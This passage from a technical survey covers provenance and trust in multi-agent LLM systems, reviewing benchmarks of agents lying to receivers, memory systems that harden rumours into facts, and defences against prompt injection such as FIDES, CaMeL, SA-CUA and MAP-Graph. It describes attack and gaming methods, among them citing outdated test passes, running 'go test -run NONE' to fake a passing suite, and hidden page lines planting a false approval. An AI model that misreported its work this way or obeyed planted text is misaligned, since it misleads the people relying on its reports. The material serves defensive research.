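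In all ten accepted lies, the sender cited a real event that later events had made out of date. In five, a test suite passed, somebody changed the code, and the suite then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice, and the sender cited the first version. PCM had correctly established that the earlier event happened, but its claims don't cover what happened afterwards. A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence.

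PCM accepted ten of 712 lies, or 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2.6%. But this rate depends on the mix of lies in the benchmark. All ten relied on a real event that had since been overtaken, and PCM accepted every lie of this kind. If half the lies in some deployment were like this, PCM might accept about half of all lies. The interval doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the messages were a random sample, and Ghosh designed them to cover particular attacks.

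PCM rejected 626 of the other lies and returned "accept-unproven" for 76. A careless receiver that also paid on "accept-unproven" would pay on 86 lies in total, or about 12%.

The two honest claims that PCM rejected were about web pages that did not exist. In each case the agent reached the server, which replied with a "not found" error. PCM's log records only whether a request succeeded, so PCM found no evidence of a successful request. PCM also rejected 18 of 35 true messages that used unusual formats, including some that wrote 12000 as 12000.0. An honest sender can avoid most of these problems by following the specification, but a system that already writes numbers another way would have to change.

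B's checks take about a millisecond, but a sender may have to wait about a second after an event for a signed root that covers the new record.

### Comparison with deployed protocols

Ghosh also ran the same messages through models of six deployed protocols. The table shows what each model checks and how many of the 712 lies it accepted.

| Protocol | What the receiver checks | Lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
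| A2A with a signed Agent Card | Who signed the sender's public description | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| Signed web requests (RFC 9421) with replay checks | The sender's signature, the request's age and whether it has arrived before | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | Whether a trusted log contains the attached records | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | A purchase permission signed with a certified personal key | 509 |
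| AP2 | A signed purchase permission and its limits | 504 |

The protocols that mainly authenticate the sender caught almost nothing except repeated or misdirected messages. SCITT caught 162 lies, mostly those with altered records or invalid proofs. It missed nearly all the lies in which a sender attached a genuine record to a false claim, because it has no rule for matching the two. A receiver that required a message to pass the AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 checks still accepted 365 lies, or 51.3%.

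AP2 and Verifiable Intent cover permission to make purchases. They caught most of the lies about approvals and grants but none of the 450 about tests, hosts and files, which they were not designed to check. They would score much better on a benchmark that contained only payments. The comparison is therefore useful for finding gaps between protocols, but not for ranking them.

Ghosh built the six models from the protocols' specifications and did not run the protocols' software. A deployed product may include checks that its specification doesn't require. However, the AP2 model rejected some lies only because the benchmark's messages lacked data that it needed. Ghosh's best estimate without this advantage is 553 accepted lies instead of 504.

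A fairer comparison is between two versions of PCM. The receiver accepted 643 lies when it checked only the PCM signer's signature, and ten when it ran all of PCM's checks. Both versions received the same messages and trusted the same signer, so the difference comes from checking the evidence, the grants, the request and whether the message had arrived before.

Even so, Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the lies and released both checkers. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including 13 that had nothing to do with outdated evidence. The two checkers also disagreed on five messages containing numbers such as 1e400, which one read as infinity and the other as an error. Ghosh fixed these faults, added 47 messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. This is a sensible way to improve a protocol, but the final score partly reflects fixes for faults the same benchmark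 had already exposed, and someone else's collection of lies might well expose more faults.

The four predictions have no public timestamp from before the results, so readers have to take Ghosh's word that they came first. The two reported failures make it less likely that Ghosh adjusted the predictions afterwards.

### Trusting the signer

B still has to trust the signer, even though it no longer has to trust A. The signer uses one key for the messages, the grants and the roots of the log, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. A thief could write a grant in Alice's name for any amount and attach a log that appears to support it. PCM allows outside witnesses to sign the log's roots too, which makes the records harder to fake or rewrite. The witnesses don't sign messages or grants, so they can't stop a thief from forging those.

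Ghosh argues that the signer is easier to protect than an agent because it does a few fixed tasks, contains no language model, and can run on another computer or under another organisation's control. In the benchmark, however, the signer and the executor ran in a single program. The results therefore show what happens when an agent lies to an honest signer, but don't test whether a compromised agent could break into one.

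Who runs the signer also matters. Suppose B belongs to the merchant, and A belongs to a customer's company that also runs the signer. B's evidence then comes from an organisation that gains from the refund. The signer is independent of A's model but not of A's owner. The merchant could require a signer run by a third party, or have its own executor run the tests.

B also has to trust the executors, because it identifies a call's type by the name of its tool. If an executor ran a web request but logged it under the name of the command-line tool, B could mistake a successful request for a successful test. PCM's specification forbids this mislabeling, but B can't detect a violation from the log.

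### What a proven claim leaves open

A genuine record that a test command succeeded may not show that any tests ran. The command `go test -run NONE` selects no tests and still reports success. An agent could also write a configuration file that makes a test suite skip everything. In both cases, PCM would correctly prove that the command ran and succeeded. Ghosh therefore requires receivers to compare the command with a list of test suites they accept. Even a listed command can mislead if the agent can edit the folder in which it runs.

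Because A chooses which records to send, B can't use them to confirm that Alice didn't later withdraw her approval, or that A hasn't already asked another agent to pay. For a fact such as "nobody has refunded this order", B has to check the payment system directly.

Recommendations are even harder to check, because no event makes them true. Suppose A advises B to refund a customer because the product was faulty. A signer could log that A opened the order record, and an executor could log that A downloaded the customer's photographs. Neither record would establish that the product was faulty or that a refund was the right remedy. Having another agent review the advice would only add another opinion and a record of the review.

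B can still separate the facts from the judgement in a recommendation. It can ask for evidence that the customer paid $120, look up the merchant's refund policy, and treat A's conclusion as advice. If the policy leaves the decision to a person, B should send the case to someone entitled to make it. PCM can then prove that this person approved the refund, but it can't prove that the decision was a good one.

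## Keeping labels attached through summaries and memory

Under PCM, B can learn that Alice's approval is proven and that the test results are only A's claim. B's memory software may then shorten the exchange to "Refund on order 81 approved, tests passed". An agent that reads this note next week can't tell that only one statement was proven, or that Alice's permission lasted an hour.

The note is derived state, which is content made from other content, such as summaries, merged memories and conclusions. A signature covers only the exact text that somebody signed, so it doesn't carry over to derived state, where the text is different. *Silence Is Endorsement* reports that handoffs between agents often lose the label marking an authorisation as unverified, and that approval of risky requests then rises.

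### How memory software turns a remark into a fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to rewrite conversations as short, standalone facts. Kwon entered five versions of a false remark that an employee had become an admin. In one version, the speaker mentioned it in passing while complaining about a broken coffee machine. mem0 stored that the employee "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". The record had a date but didn't show who had made the remark or how casually.

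Both products stored all five remarks as plain facts. A control system that saved each message word for word necessarily kept the speaker every time. This result shows that the products drop the speaker and the setting. It doesn't show whether they also drop words of doubt, such as "probably", because none of the remarks contained any.

A smaller test of a third product, Zep, gives better evidence about how doubt is recorded. Kwon gave Zep claims about 12 people. Zep recorded none of the claims containing "probably" as plain facts, but it did record 11 of 12 rumours that way. It also removed the speaker from all 12 claims that had named one. Zep keeps the original message too, so a careful reader could still find it.

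Kwon measured the effect on decisions by giving the mem0 record to an agent that controlled access to files. The agent could grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. The four clearance levels, from lowest to highest, were viewer, editor, admin and owner, and the employee was really a viewer. All five models tested granted every request that an admin could make and denied only requests that needed owner clearance.

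This can happen without an attacker. Kwon also wrote conversations in which the promotion had been real but the employee had since lost it. When the same conversation included the correction, both products updated their records, and the agent made no unauthorised grants in 16 requests. When the correction happened elsewhere, both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

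### Wording, warnings and a second source

Kwon next put the false claim straight into the prompt and varied its wording. The table shows how often each model granted access that the employee should not have had.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
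| A user states that it is admin | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The "system of record" lists admin (forged) | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| She is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumour has it that she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% depends on Kwon's mix of requests, so the comparison between rows matters more than the number. Naming a source made little difference except to Haiku, and the models granted access as readily on a forged official source as on a bare statement. They granted access much less often when the sentence itself expressed doubt, but "reportedly" hardly helped: four models still granted 81% of requests, and Llama granted 68%. When Sonnet explained its decisions, it usually noted that nobody had verified the clearance, but granted access anyway. The newer GPT-5.4 granted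 only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay, so stronger models may interpret such wording better.

Kwon tested whether adding a warning to the memory would solve the problem, comparing a plain memory with one marked "unverified" and one with an instruction not to trust it and to escalate. The test used the access agent and a second agent that approved expenses against a remembered budget. That budget was too high, so an agent that relied on it would overspend. The table shows the rate of wrong decisions.

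| Model | Budget: plain / unverified / distrust | Access: plain / unverified / distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% / 6% / 0% | 77% / 18% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% / 19% / 0% | 77% / 33% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% / 34% / 6% | 77% / 71% / 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% / 66% / 0% | 77% / 77% / 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66% / 63% / 0% | 77% / 77% / 0% |

The "unverified" mark had little or no effect on some models. The instruction to distrust the memory nearly eliminated errors, but only because the agents stopped deciding requests themselves. When Kwon repeated the access test with that instruction and a correct memory, all five models escalated every request.

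Kwon got better results by giving three of the models a second source, an authoritative directory that listed the employee's true clearance, and telling them to check the memory against it. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama then decided every request correctly and escalated none. They also followed the directory when the memory came with no warning, so the improvement came from the directory, not the instruction.

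The directory in this test was always right, and Kwon did not try one that was out of date or under an attacker's control. The result also suggests a simpler design where, if a reliable directory exists, the action gate looks up the clearance itself and the memory does not affect the permission. For the refund, the gate should read Alice's signed grant and ignore B's note about it.

Kwon also instructed the model that writes the memories to keep any doubt expressed in the original. This cut wrong grants on rumours from 45% to 10%, and confident statements remained usable. But it can't stop an attacker who states a lie confidently.

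These scenarios are constructed, and their settings make each model's answers repeatable. The results show how the models behaved in those cases but can't show how often deployed memory systems make such mistakes.

### Unsupported claims along a chain of agents

A claim can also change when agents pass it on without storing it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through chains of five agents. They chose claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that its evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next but received no evidence to verify it with.

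Some chains used one model throughout, and Cao and Dou ran these with five different small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A mixed chain used all five, always in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. In half the tests, agents received only the previous agent's text. In the others, they also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return that record with their summary. The output passed only if it met five conditions:

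1. It was valid JSON, a standard data format, and contained the text of the claim.
2. The support status matched the one the agent had received.
3. The source matched.
4. The evidence matched.
5. The history and the count of handoffs were right for that stage.

The table shows how many outputs still meant the same as the original claim, and how many records passed all five checks.

| Result | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
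|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning: one model, text only | 74.7% | 68.9% | 65.8% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Same meaning: one model, with record | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Same meaning: mixed chain, text only | 93.5% | 90.3% | 79.3% | 41.6% | 31.3% |
| Same meaning: mixed chain, with record | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| Record passed: one model | 90.5% | 84.3% | 91.9% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
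| Record passed: mixed chain | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 64.6% | 99.9% |

In the mixed chain without records, the share of each output that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported rose from 6% at the first stage to 59% at the last. With records, the share at the last stage was 3%.

The improvement is large, but the records may not explain all of it. Agents with records received the claim in a separate field and had to return it in one, which may have encouraged them to copy it, while agents without records wrote free text. Cao and Dou did not test the same format with the provenance removed, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the provenance. Another model judged whether the meaning had changed. Cao and Dou tuned it on 145 examples with labels a person had reviewed, but they don't report its accuracy.

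Granite's 99.9% in the last row of the table applies only to its own stage, because each check compares an agent's output with the record supplied at that stage. At most 64.6% of records survived the whole chain, because only that share passed Mistral's stage.

Mistral damaged about a third of the records when its only task was to copy them. A builder can avoid this by having the model write only the summary and using ordinary software to attach the original record to it.

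### The label on a combined item

That software can copy a label when one claim passes through unchanged, but it needs a rule when a summary draws on several inputs. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues use the standard rule from information-flow control. A derived item takes the lowest integrity level of its inputs, and only those who may read every input may read it. For an item *d* made from inputs x₁ to xₙ:

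I(*d*) = min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

R(*d*) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

Here, I is the integrity level, on an ordering like those described earlier, and R is the set of permitted readers. The example below adds a level for agents' reports between FIDES's trusted and untrusted levels and combines three inputs about order 81.

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment record | Verified | Alice, Bruno, Chen |
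| A's test report | Reported by an agent | Alice, Chen |
| Customer's email | From outside | Alice, Bruno |
| **Summary of all three** | **From outside** | **Alice** |

The summary gets the lowest level because any sentence in it might come from the email. Bruno may read the payment record and the email but not the summary, because it might reveal A's test report. If B leaves out the email, the summary's level rises to "reported by an agent" and Chen may read it too.

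Like Raja's rule for chains, this one sets only an upper limit. It assumes the summariser adds no errors, and Cao and Dou's text-only chains show how risky that is. A careful builder could therefore label a model's output no higher than "reported by an agent", even when all its inputs are verified.

Costa and colleagues also describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written to an item. When items are combined, their lists merge, so the label on this summary would list the payment system, A and the customer. Someone later tracing the source of a mistake would find that list more useful than the label "from outside".

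Neither kind of label passes on permission. Even if the payment record in the example were Alice's signed grant, the summary would not be a grant. The summary can include a reference to the original, which the gate then checks directly.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Under these rules, integrity never rises and the set of readers never grows. One outside email puts B's summary at the lowest integrity level, and every later summary that uses it gets the same level. If two inputs have no readers in common, nobody may read the result. This happens quickly inside a model's context, since every output inherits the labels of every input.

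Costa and colleagues tested policy checks on a basic agent that put all tool results into its context. In a simulated Slack workspace, the agent completed 93% of tasks without the checks and 20% with them. Most of the blocked work was harmless, but the checks stopped it because the agent had already read something untrusted.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, suggest labelling each memory separately instead of giving a whole session one label. In their example, a session contains a user's preference, which is trusted and public, a private email, which is trusted and secret, and a web excerpt, which is untrusted and public. A single label for the session would have to be "untrusted and secret", although none of the three items is both. *AgentKernel* instead describes this procedure:

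1. Divide the session into segments with known sources.
2. Extract possible memories from it.
3. Find the segments that support each memory.
4. Search for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the memory well enough.
5. If several such labels exist and none ranks above another, keep them all.

In order 81, the memory "the customer paid $120" depends only on the payment record, so it could stay verified even though B read the customer's email in the same session.

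The procedure depends on dividing the session correctly. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, which might give a memory a better label than it deserves. They accept this risk because session labels make most memories unusable, and they rely on separate limits on tools to contain the damage. They defend the design with a security analysis rather than a test of how often its labels are right.

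An input can also influence a memory without supporting it. Suppose the customer's email leads B to save the fact that order 81 cost $120 but leave out the fact that the merchant has already refunded it. The payment record supports the saved memory, but the email determined what B would remember. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that influence can make behaviour unsafe even when the content alone would not.

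Tracking influence more precisely is possible but still unreliable. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. Of 140 cases in which no information passed from the source to the action, FIDES wrongly flagged 94 and NeuroTaint one. Of 40 cases in which the source affected the action indirectly, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint three. But NeuroTaint also flagged all 14 harmless cases with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES flagged nine. NeuroTaint's developers ran these tests themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information each source contributed, but a gate would then need a threshold for blocking an action.

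### How CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the planner

Another remedy is to stop untrusted text from reaching the model that makes decisions. CaMeL and FIDES both follow the "dual LLM" pattern, in which a planner model chooses the actions, normally without seeing untrusted content, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that content. Ordinary code outside both models tracks the labels and checks each tool call.

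*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL and FIDES differ. CaMeL's planner writes its plan as code, and the plan can't depend on what tools later return. A malicious email therefore can't add a payment to the plan, but CaMeL also struggles with requests such as "deal with whatever the customers ask for today". FIDES plans one step at a time and can choose to look at a tool's result, but doing so restricts its later actions.

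Suppose Alice asks an agent that runs on FIDES to summarise three customer emails and send the summary to Bruno:

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary, which FIDES puts in another variable with an untrusted label.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with Bruno as the recipient and the second variable as the message.
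4. The policy engine checks that the decision to send came from trusted input. Under a stricter policy, it also checks that Bruno may read everything in the message.

The emails can't change the recipient, because the planner never read them. But a malicious email could make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary. Costa and colleagues note this risk and suggest a stricter policy when the content matters too. Bruno also needs to know that the summary came from untrusted text.

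Sometimes the planner needs information from the emails, such as whether a customer wants a refund. It can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type, and a policy may allow its use because one bit can carry little of an instruction. Otherwise the planner can open the variable, but then the planner's whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks later actions that require a trusted decision.

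Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The completion rates below are simple averages over its four simulated environments, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

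Hiding untrusted text prevented most attacks, but only the policy checks prevented all of them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still reported three successful attacks against the full version of FIDES, which the researchers discounted after reviewing them by hand. Across the agents they tested, the discounted cases included calls that the policy had blocked and messages that it permitted. A result of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack violated the chosen policies, and a looser policy would let more harmful actions through without changing the score.

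With policy checks off, FIDES completed about 24 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent, a much larger gap than the 6.3% quoted earlier from the paper's summary. Some of the loss was deliberate, since many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both had policy checks.

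The guarantee covers information that passes directly into an action. An attacker who can watch which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about hidden data. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all such leaks would forbid too much ordinary work.

Kolluri and colleagues report that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because an unprotected agent is only safe to use if a person approves its consequential actions. They therefore counted the tasks that each agent could finish without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3% of tasks, the basic agent with flow labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%.

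### Raising a label through endorsement

If integrity could only fall, agents could not use an outside fact even after somebody had checked it. Endorsement, a deliberate decision to raise a label, makes this possible. It should come from somebody entitled to vouch for the content, since otherwise any agent could endorse claims to get others to believe them. For example, Alice's manager might be entitled to confirm a refund policy, but the customer who wants the refund is not.

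Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. It has access to the policies and can ask the user to endorse a hidden document before opening it. In their example, an email contains ten tasks that each require a protected action. If the user endorses the email once, the agent carries out all ten tasks; otherwise the user has to approve ten calls.

PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help using o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across its completed tasks and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks overall. The researchers counted the points where an agent would have needed a person and assumed that the person would answer correctly, rather than testing with real users.

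That assumption matters more for endorsement than for approving a single call. If the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the system treats the instruction as trusted from then on, and the ten later checks won't catch it. Endorsing one value, such as an order number, is safer than endorsing a whole document.

Software can sometimes endorse a value without asking a person. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, describe SA-CUA, an agent that works by clicking and typing on a screen. The agent shows its planner only the parts of the screen that its rules identify as trusted, and hides the rest. Before the planner can use a hidden value in a consequential action, the value must be endorsed. First, a component that has not seen the value uses trusted sources to work out what to expect. Fixed code then compares the value with that expectation.

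The order of the steps keeps the text around a value from influencing the check on it. Suppose a customer's email gives an account number for the refund. If B asked a second model whether the number looked right, the email could include an explanation that persuades that model. Instead, B's software can get the number from the original payment record and compare the two. The attacker can still cause a mismatch but can't get a different account accepted. Kwon's directory worked for a similar reason, because it held the right answer independently of the memory.

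Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for screens. The table shows how many tasks each completed with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting on or reacting to a post, under attack | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Attacker adds a harmful step to the instructions | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
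| Attacker substitutes a false value | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary desktop and application tasks, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

Attackers succeeded against the unprotected agent on 46.2% of the tasks with an added harmful step and 43.6% of those with a false value, but never against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA. SA-CUA has a clear advantage over CaMeL-CUA, but the researchers designed its endorsement methods around similar tasks. On ordinary work, SA-CUA still completed little more than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. In a run with GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching.

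Limits on the form of an answer can't stop false values such as a lookalike email address. Seip and colleagues also tried ten of their harder attacks on two Claude models with Anthropic's normal protections. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times sending a sales report to an impostor with a similar address. Checking the user's contact book would have caught both addresses.

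The check is only as reliable as the reference it uses. SA-CUA accepts GitHub as an authority on software packages, although anyone can publish there, because many tasks have no better source. It also accepts the planner's prior knowledge, which may be wrong. Some values have no independent reference. If a user asks for a laptop in good condition, the only evidence may be the seller's description, which SA-CUA can't endorse. B has the same problem with a customer's claim that a parcel arrived broken, so any summary should attribute the claim to the customer.

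## Deciding whether an input may be read, stored or acted on

Most memory software decides only whether an entry is relevant enough to retrieve. An entry is relevant if it helps answer the question, and admissible if this agent may use it for this purpose. The customer's email demanding a refund is highly relevant to order 81, but it can't authorize B to pay.

Whether an agent should admit an entry depends on the question as well as the entry. In one example from *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks which Lisbon departure date belongs in an out-of-office reply. A note with 7 March matches the question, but a later note says the original flight on 14 March is going ahead, so the agent should leave out the 7 March note. In another, a user asks how the timing of a medicine has changed, and the agent can't answer without the outdated notes.

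Their framework checks whether an entry belongs to the person concerned, whether policy permits the use, and whether the entry's status as current or outdated fits the question. An entry is admissible if it passes all three checks, inadmissible if it fails any, and unresolved otherwise.

The text of an input is seldom enough to decide whether it may be read, stored or acted on. In a trial on 72 cases, two verifiers that read only the text caught no violations when they had to keep at least 99% of the required evidence. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly about whose memory an entry was (0.98) but hardly at all about whether policy prohibited its use (0.08), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 0.08 is imprecise because few entries in the sample were prohibited, but it is still a good reason to take permissions from a recorded policy rather than from anyone's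 reading of the text.

### The possible outcomes

A check that can only allow or block will refuse many legitimate requests because their evidence is incomplete. The memory system MAP-Graph instead has five outcomes, shown here with refund examples.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The use is permitted and the evidence is good enough | Alice's grant covers the $120 refund |
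| Block | The use is forbidden | The request is for order 95, which the grant doesn't cover |
| Redact | Only part of the input is admissible | B answers the customer but leaves out an internal fraud note |
| Verify again | B can still obtain the missing evidence | B has only A's word about the tests, so it asks for the executor's record |
| Ask a person | Only a person can supply what is missing | Nobody has approved the refund yet |

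An agent that verifies an input again needs a rule for when to stop. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) proposes that the agent first look for any relevant evidence it can still obtain, then stop without acting if a necessary condition remains unresolved or turns out to be false.

A builder also has to decide what happens when rules disagree or when none applies. In *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule denies the action, it goes to review when evidence is missing or no rule covers it. A newly installed payment tool that has no rule yet therefore goes to review instead of running by default.

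### How MAP-Graph ranks memories and gates actions

MAP-Graph keeps a graph of which agents, sources and earlier memories contributed to each memory. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, use this graph in three steps:

1. Remove every memory that the requesting agent may not read.
2. Rank the remaining memories by similarity to the query multiplied by path trust, and return the top five.
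3. When the agent proposes an action, test the supporting memories against a standard that depends on the action's risk.

Path trust is a number from 0 to 1 that rates a memory's history. For a readable memory, it is

ρ = S × I × F × V × A, capped at 1.

- S is the lowest trust rating among the memory's original sources, or 0.80 if the graph records none.
- I starts at 1. MAP-Graph multiplies it by 0.25 if the history includes an untrusted or poisoned item, by 0.45 for a private item and by 0.15 for a revoked one.
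- F falls as agents rewrite the content. A summary costs 0.10 and each transformation of an earlier memory costs 0.03, but F never drops below 0.35.
- V adds 5% for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 20%.
- A is the reliability of the agent that wrote the memory, normally 0.95.

Suppose B searches for memories about refunding order 81. The similarities and source ratings below are invented, but the other values follow MAP-Graph's constants.

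| Memory | Similarity | Path trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud team's restricted note | 0.95 | Not needed | Removed, because B may not read it |
| Summary of the customer's email | 0.90 | 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Summary of A's test report | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.87 × 0.95 = 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Payment record | 0.70 | 0.95 × 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 0.66 |

Similarity alone would put the fraud note first and the payment record last. MAP-Graph removes the note and puts the payment record first. The order of the steps matters because low trust only moves a memory down the list. The email summary still reaches B in third place, and the fraud note would have reached B too if MAP-Graph had just given it a low trust score.

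The gate requires a path trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low-risk or medium-risk action, and 0.85 for a high-risk action. If B relies only on the summary of A's test report, which has a trust of 0.66, it may tell the customer that the tests passed and open a case for review. But if the merchant classes refunds as high-risk, the gate stops the $120 payment and requires another check or a person's decision.

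Before applying the thresholds, the gate blocks outright any high-risk action if a memory supporting it has an untrusted, private or revoked item in its history. If B's search for the refund returns the summary of the customer's email, the gate blocks the payment. This protects against planted text, but most refunds begin with a customer's message, so a merchant that applied the rule strictly would have to send much of its ordinary work to a person.

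The thresholds also don't check whether anyone approved an action. The gate compares the threshold with the highest trust among the supporting memories. Suppose B relies on the payment record and the summary of A's test report, and neither has a problem in its history. The record's 0.95 clears the 0.85 threshold, so these rules would allow the refund even though neither memory shows that anyone approved it. Path trust rates how reliable a memory's history is, so B must still test Alice's grant separately.

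### What the MAP-Graph experiments measured

Wang and colleagues ran MAP-Graph and seven other memory designs on 2,700 synthetic tasks each, covering office work, software engineering and research. They then removed parts of MAP-Graph to see what each contributed. Every task ended in a proposed action with one correct outcome. The "exact decision" metric counts only that outcome. "Task success" also counts any other restrictive outcome when the correct one was not "allow".

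| Version | Task success | Exact decision | Unsafe actions | Unauthorized reads that went through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory without checks | 67.30% | 40.93% | 28.37% | 100% |
| Lineage check before high-risk actions | 74.37% | 51.07% | 21.19% | 100% |
| Labels on each memory, no history | 74.67% | 46.41% | 20.81% | 43.08% |
| MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 72.70% | 1.52% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without path trust | 87.37% | 56.44% | 8.56% | 0% |
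| MAP-Graph without the action gate | 69.44% | 42.63% | 27.00% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the permission filter | 96.00% | 78.63% | 0.04% | 100% |

The 94.96% task success rate makes MAP-Graph look more accurate than it is. Some restriction was correct in 1,740 of the 2,700 tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 64%, not far below shared memory without checks. MAP-Graph's exact decisions are more informative, and 737 of them were wrong. In 601 of these it was right to restrict the action but chose the wrong restriction, for example by redacting when it should have blocked. In 95 it restricted an action it should have allowed, and in 41 it allowed an action it should have stopped. All 41 were among the 450 tasks that varied the risk of the action, which suggests that the risk rules are the weakest part of the design.

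Removing the permission filter improved task success and exact decisions and nearly eliminated unsafe actions, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden memory succeeded. The forbidden memories gave the model useful information, and the action gate still prevented most misuse of it, although the gate couldn't undo the reads. A builder who looked only at the final actions would have chosen the version with no access control.

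The last column gives the percentage of observed attempts that succeeded, and the number of attempts varied widely between designs. On a subset of 540 tasks, shared memory let through all 48 attempts, while the design with labels but no history let through 990 of 2,324.

The benchmark supplied each memory's owner, visibility, source trust and status, and the risk of each action, so the results show how well the rules work with correct labels, not whether a real system could obtain those labels. Removing whole parts doesn't show whether 0.85 is a better threshold than 0.75. Each version ran once, on templated tasks with simulated actions and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the 540-task subset, MAP-Graph also made the most exact decisions with two other small models. With GLM-4-9B, however, the design with labels but no history had slightly higher task success.

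### How SAFE-Mem matches a memory to its use

MAP-Graph gives a memory one trust value and changes the threshold. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead determines what sort of statement a memory may serve as, because a page can be a good source for what a review said without being a good source for what the user's team decided. In the paper's example, an assistant summarizes a review of password managers, and a hidden line on the page states that the user's team has approved a product called LockNest. Three weeks later, the user asks which password manager the team should adopt, and the assistant recommends LockNest because of the false approval.

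SAFE-Mem sorts claims into five kinds, ordered by how much they bind the agent.

| Kind, from weakest to strongest | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reports what a source said | The customer wrote that the parcel was broken |
| Attribute | States a fact about somebody | Alice works in Leeds |
| Preference | Guides choices made for somebody | Alice prefers refunds to replacements |
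| Rule | Applies whenever its condition holds | Check the payment record before each refund |
| Permission | Changes what the agent may do or whom it may believe | A may refund order 81 |

A model assigns each claim its kind, κ. The claim's authority, α, is the strongest kind that its source can establish, and it depends on how the text arrived. A user's own words can establish anything up to a permission. Another person's words in a conversation can establish an attribute, while a web page, email or tool output can establish only a description. A claim *x* counts at the lower of the two levels:

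λ(*x*) = min(κ(*x*), α(*x*)).

When a request comes in, a model that sees only the request decides what kind of claim it needs, *u*, and which person it concerns, *t*. SAFE-Mem admits the claim if

λ(*x*) ≥ *u*, and either *u* is "description" or the claim's authority covers *t*.

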